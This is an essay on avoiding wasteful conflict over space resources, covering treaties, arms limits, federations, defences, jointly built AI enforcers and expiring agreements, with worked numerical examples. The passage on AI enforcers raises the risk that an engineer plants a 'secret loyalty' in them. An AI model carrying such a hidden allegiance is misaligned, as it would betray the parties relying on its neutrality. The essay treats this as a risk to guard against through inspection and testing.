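Preventing conflict can never be fully separated from making judgements about values. A power that tortures digital minds inside its own borders is not attacking another power, so a rule against interference would protect it. Adopting that rule is therefore a judgement about values. A ban on force would also leave most extortion in place, because a power could still threaten to create suffering inside its own borders.

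### Dividing space before anyone leaves

A race for territory makes sense only if the winner gets to keep the territory. In Wei Dai's two-galaxy contest, the players burned a quarter of all resources. If they had divided the empty galaxy beforehand and trusted each other to respect the division, they would have burned nothing. Dividing nine-tenths of it and racing for the rest would have burned 2.5%.

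Current law doesn't divide up space. The main agreement, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, bars claims of sovereignty over the Moon. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, call the treaty "deeply aspirational" and point out that it gives peaceful research no priority over other uses of space.

The treaty is also unclear about which private uses of space resources would break it, and national laws and missions are setting precedents. According to the essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, US law already allows companies to mine asteroids. Two missions, Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx, brought back asteroid material, and their operators assumed ownership of it with little backlash. The essay concludes that anyone may legally build a *Dyson swarm*, a huge collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun.

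In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources holds them indefinitely. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he suggests that governments agree to read the Outer Space Treaty as making such grabs clearly illegal. They could also prepare another system of allocation in case that agreement breaks down once space resources become valuable enough.

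80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also favours allocating property in advance and agreeing how to settle disputes, partly because a long delay might require more international agreement than is achievable.

Nobody has worked out what a fair allocation would be. MacAskill asks whether everyone should get an equal share, whether future or digital people should get a share, and what to do about people who don't want distant stars. He also asks whether owners could create beings that suffer terribly.

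A leading power might refuse to share at all. In *Military Human Spaceflight Is Key to Future U.S. Space Superiority*, Pumroy argues that the first to secure certain conditions on the Moon will define the rules of the space economy. Leaders who believe this have a reason to secure those conditions before they negotiate.

MacAskill argues for sharing the benefits of superintelligent AI because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The two are equally good for someone who values every slice equally, so this argument works best on leaders whose desires are easy to satisfy. But if winning the whole pie means destroying part of it, the guaranteed share is better even for someone who values every slice equally.

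Enforcing the division would be harder than agreeing to it. Suppose a treaty gives a galaxy to one power, but another power's ship gets there a million years earlier. If defenders have a strong advantage, the power that arrived first can keep the galaxy.

Inspectors could check each ship's destination before launch, since a ship travelling close to the speed of light would need enormous energy to turn towards another galaxy. They couldn't check the ships that settlers build after arriving, so the settlers would still have to want to follow the rules.

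Allocated property would therefore remove much of the waste from racing, but parties would still need to defend their shares. The system could also grow into a unified order, because it may need shared institutions, much as a land registry needs a court to settle disputes and a way to enforce the court's decisions. It could collapse if one party became strong enough to take the others' shares.

### Limiting weapons

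Arms limits reduce the resources that go to deterrence but don't slow the race for territory. They can't eliminate this use of resources entirely, because disarming too far would make an attack worthwhile.

Even within the Solar System, someone might be able to cheat by building a Dyson swarm in secret. They could pose as an asteroid mining company, work on the far side of the Sun, or turn the thin panels edge-on to Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide the swarm, and not for long. A commenter on the essay thought even this unlikely, because the project would need a research effort larger than Apollo.

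But a short delay in noticing could matter a lot, because each panel helps power the construction of more. The essay estimates that the panels' area could grow about 80-fold in four years. A rival that noticed a $500 million project after four years would need $40 billion to catch up. If growth were steady, a rival that noticed after one year would need only about $1.5 billion.

Inspection between stars relies on information that is years out of date. If a neighbour 50 light-years away starts building a weapon that takes 500 years to finish, the others have 450 years to respond after they see the work begin. If the weapon takes ten years, it could be launched before they know it exists.

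MacAskill thinks powers could restrain themselves without an enforcer by monitoring each other. For example, the United States and China might each pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year, and keep the pledge as long as the other did. Game theorists call this an *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a repeated game in which each side gains by cheating once but may lose more when the other responds.

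For example, suppose each side gets 3 units of benefit a year if both keep the pledge, 1 if neither does, and 5 in a year when it alone cheats. Each values next year's benefits 90% as much as this year's. Keeping the pledge forever is then worth 30 to each side, while cheating now and facing retaliation every year after is worth only 14.

Now suppose that cheating might also bring permanent dominance, worth 5 every year. If the chance exceeds about 44%, cheating is better than complying. Mutual monitoring therefore deters cheating only while no single breach is likely to bring permanent dominance.

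SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to a podcast episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026). The United States might then be able to lock rivals out of space, though they could fight back by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build this capability but hold back from using it. The lead could still affect a bargain with China.

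Inspections to verify arms limits could themselves lead to a unified order. Inspectors would need access to every factory and computer that might produce a weapon, so whoever controlled the inspectors would learn a great deal about how to defeat each member.

### A federation that only keeps the peace

A federation could divide territory among its members, limit their arms, and keep its own forces to enforce both. This would remove most of the waste from racing, arming and war. The federation would still have to pay for its forces and administration, and its members could still threaten each other without breaking its rules.

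The balance of forces between a federation and its members would be hard to set. If members keep no weapons, they can't resist a federation that exceeds its powers. If each member keeps enough to resist the federation on its own, members can also fight each other.

A balance may exist somewhere in between. Suppose the federation has 100 units of force and each of its ten members has 15. Six members together have 90 and can't defeat it, but seven have 105 and can. Most of the members could therefore overthrow a tyrannical federation, while a small alliance couldn't break the peace. (This assumes that strength simply adds up and that no side has a defensive advantage.)

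Peacekeeping can require a lot of control. If any region could build a weapon that destroyed everyone, the federation would have to inspect every region. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that some computer attacks might cause worldwide problems under centralised power but not in a more decentralised world.

Most of the cost of enforcing international agreements centrally is fixed. Once that cost is paid, making the system last many times longer might be cheap. So a federation whose founders wanted a century of peace could end up with most of what a permanent government needs.

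They also describe how an institution with limited powers might have to choose between its principles. Suppose it is committed to staying in power, obeying the public and leaving people's beliefs alone. If a new technology makes the public want to replace it, it can't keep all three commitments. A federation designed to step down in that situation is better protected against tyranny but more likely to collapse.

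Distance makes collapse more likely too. Most colonies could never report home, so a federation across many galaxies would consist largely of copies of the same charter. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a central galactic authority as extremely unlikely for this reason, unless someone finds a way to travel faster than light.

### Relying on strong defences

Powers might not need an agreement if attacks rarely succeeded. The same essay guesses that a star system with a Dyson swarm could hold off an equal attacker with a fifth of the attacker's resources, or perhaps as little as a twentieth. Its reasons include early warning from a cloud of debris around the system and the defender's ability to make repairs on the spot. An attacker 100 light-years away would also have to wait a century after its strike landed to see whether it had worked.

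These ratios assume a single attacker. At one to five, a system attacked by five equal neighbours using all their resources would need all of its own to survive. At one to twenty, it would need a quarter of them. Unless the defensive advantage is very large, powers would still need alliances.

Even undisturbed systems would have to keep watch and maintain their debris clouds, or a beam weapon could destroy them without warning. This would permanently take up some resources, but probably far less than a fifth, since a power doesn't have to use up its reserves in peacetime.

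Strong defences would reduce the waste from conquest but could make the race for territory worse, because whoever arrived first would keep the land forever. These defences would also come late. According to the essay, fights between spacecraft would probably favour the attacker, and a new colony would need about 20 years to build even a primitive Dyson swarm.

A single ruler could also emerge before interstellar defences matter, because whoever dominated the Sun's energy could stop anyone else from leaving the Solar System. The essay therefore gives about a 70% chance that the long-term future will be decided on Earth and 30% that it will be decided in the Solar System, with almost no chance that competition between stars will decide it. These figures are personal guesses, and the estimates of defensive strength don't come from a worked-out model either.

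### Machines that enforce a bargain

Commitment problems could undermine many of these agreements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals with very different values might solve this by agreeing on goals that represent all of their interests, designing AI systems together to pursue those goals, and giving the systems enough military power to enforce the deal.

In the earlier example of two evenly matched powers, one attacked because it expected to grow weaker. That war leaves each with only 40% on average. With a reliable enforcer, both would prefer any permanent split that gave each of them between 40% and 60% over war, and the 20% that the war would have destroyed would survive.

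The deal has to come before power shifts too far. If the declining power waited until its chance of winning was 20%, its rival would have no reason to accept an equal split.

Both sides would also have to trust the machines. An engineer on one side might give them a secret loyalty, so each side would want to inspect the design, test the finished systems and control part of the hardware. The two sides would need a solution to the alignment problem that convinced them both. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AI systems could make binding commitments and describes practical problems with these methods.

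The ability to make binding promises could also make conflict worse. A power that can bind itself to a treaty may also be able to bind itself to carrying out a threat. If it does so before a treaty forbids such commitments, others might have to choose between surrender and disaster.

A jointly built enforcer with overwhelming force would be a singleton, but it might only stop invasions and protect each side's share. If its designers succeeded, it wouldn't grow ambitious as a human official might. It would still have to interpret its instructions, and might have to decide, for instance, whether an extremely persuasive message to another power's citizens was an attack.

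### If the bargain is flawed

An enforcer that can't break its promises will also enforce a bad bargain. How much harm this does depends on what the bargain covers. An unfair border might not matter much on a linear view if both sides would use the land equally well. A permanent rule against interference could be far worse if it protected a power that filled its galaxies with suffering.

The founders could let people amend the bargain. The enforcer would then protect the procedure for changing the rules along with the rules themselves.

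The voting threshold would matter a lot. Suppose there are ten members, each with an independent 90% chance of supporting a good amendment and a 30% chance of supporting a bad one.

| Votes needed | Good amendment passes | Bad amendment passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 0.0006% |
| Seven of ten | 99% | 1.1% |

Seven votes looks like a much better rule for a single decision. But if someone proposes a bad amendment every century, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass within 10,000 years. Members could repeal most bad amendments later, but not one that abolished voting. It might therefore make sense to require seven votes for ordinary changes and all ten for changes to the voting system.

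### A worked comparison

Suppose that uncontrolled rivalry wastes 10% of the endowment. Full unification saves that 10% but has an 8% chance of losing everything. A narrow treaty saves 7% and has a 2% chance of losing everything, perhaps because its enforcer seizes power.

| Arrangement | Share kept after conflict | Chance of avoiding total loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 90% | 100% | 0.90 |
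| Full unification | 100% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Narrow treaty | 97% | 98% | 0.95 |

The figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumptions that value is linear, that running the treaty or the government takes no resources, and that the powers do not risk total loss without an agreement. It also depends on the treaty lasting and on people using the remaining resources equally well in all three cases.

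The treaty remains better than unification even if its own figures change quite a lot. Its risk of total loss could rise from 2% to about 5% before unification became better. If the risk stayed at 2%, the treaty would need to save only about 4% of the endowment to match unification.

The treaty could also be fairly unreliable and still be worth slightly more than unification. If it collapsed half the time, and the powers then did as well as if they had never signed it, it would be worth about 0.925. But a collapse could be worse than having no treaty, since honest members may have disarmed while others cheated. If the outcome after a collapse were worth only 0.8, the treaty would need about an 80% chance of lasting to match unification.

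The assumption about how well people use their resources is harder to defend, because the treaty stops its members from fighting but doesn't improve their values. If they got only 96% as much value from each star as a good unified order would, the treaty would be worth 0.91 and unification would be better.

If good values are rare under every arrangement, the ranking of the arrangements may not change. Suppose people with good values control only a tenth of the territory, or have only a one-in-ten chance of ruling, so that the expected value of each arrangement falls to a tenth of its original level. The treaty is then worth 0.095, unification 0.092 and no agreement 0.09.

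### What waiting costs

People who unify soon may lock in values they haven't thought about enough, but if they wait, they may lose the chance to agree on anything. How to balance these risks depends partly on how much is lost with each year of delay.

The direct loss from a pause is tiny. The edge of the reachable region is about 16 billion light-years away, measured in present-day distances, and moves inwards by roughly one light-year a year. The region therefore loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or around four of its 20 billion galaxies. Starlight also goes unused in the meantime, but a thousand-year pause would still lose less than a millionth of the endowment.

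The possible gain is much larger. Forethought's introduction to *Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, achieves 10% of what it could. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the 20% risk of not surviving.

Even a smaller improvement could justify a long pause. If a thousand years of reflection raised the value of the future from 10% to 11%, the pause would be worthwhile as long as it added no more than about a 9% chance of losing everything.

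So the danger during a pause matters far more than the delay. Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, which adds up to about 0.1% over a thousand years, thousands of times the loss from the delay alone. If human-made risks stayed at one in six per century, few civilisations would survive the pause. This supports reducing those risks first and reflecting afterwards.

Ord recommended a long reflection of this kind. MacAskill treats it as one possible version of *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In a viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and many futures would remain open.

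People who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to object to a thousand-year pause, since most people now living would die long before it ended unless medicine greatly extended their lives. But AI might make reflection much faster. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* puts the chance of solving the hard moral problems at 10–30%, mostly in cases where aligned superintelligence speeds up the work.

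Hanson objects that an authority able to hold everyone back could itself make values converge, which is harder to answer. A long reflection requires some way to stop people from leaving, and therefore much of the power that makes unification dangerous. But it doesn't require a common set of values. An enforcer could stop ships from leaving the Solar System while allowing every kind of argument and society inside it.

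### When someone leaves early

How soon dispersal makes global coordination impossible, which would itself be a lock-in, depends on how fast the ships are.

Suppose one group leaves a thousand years before everyone else, and the others find out only at the end of that time and send a radio message to its ships. Ignoring the expansion of space, the message would catch ships travelling at 99% of the speed of light while they were still close to our galaxy. If they were travelling at 99.99%, it would take about ten million years to catch them. They could have settled the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, long before it arrived.

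A group that left to escape the rules would probably ignore the message anyway.

However, one group leaving early doesn't have to end the pause. At equal speeds, a group with a thousand-year head start would reach each galaxy a thousand years before its rivals, and could spread across only a small part of a galaxy like ours before they landed elsewhere in it. The others could therefore take years to decide how to respond, as long as they didn't wait so long that the group could claim whole galaxies. They would lose more by starting a panicked race at once than by taking that time.

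### Agreements that expire

Even so, negotiators may not have long to prepare. MacAskill expects that widespread space settlement might come only a few years after people realise it is close. He suggests adding clauses to new space laws now, while few people would object. One would require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System or claims to resources there. Another would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes.

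Restrictions could also take effect only after a trigger, such as AI beginning to improve itself very quickly or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments that consider rapid space expansion far-fetched would then have little to lose by agreeing to them.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a treaty now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later help us write a better one. This is a good reason not to decide today who owns the galaxies, but it is a weaker objection to a temporary ban, which would keep the question open until the better treaty was ready.

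MacAskill also wants new institutions to expire unless people reauthorise them, for example after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. After five years its members started to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect four years later. MacAskill stresses that nobody has examined most of his proposals in depth and that some may be harmful.

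Expiry dates suit a period of rapid change better than a long reflection. A treaty that needed renewal every 20 years would need 50 renewals to last a thousand years. Even if each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the treaty would have only about an 8% chance of lasting that long. Members who expected it to lapse would also start preparing for the race beforehand, which could cause it to collapse.

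Negotiators could reduce this problem by giving different rules different defaults. The ban on leaving might continue unless most members voted to end it, while any provisional shares of the galaxies would expire unless they voted to keep them. A failed negotiation would then mean a few more years of waiting instead of a race. But members who liked the pause could block every new agreement, so the ban would need an end date or a voting threshold for ending it that fell over time.
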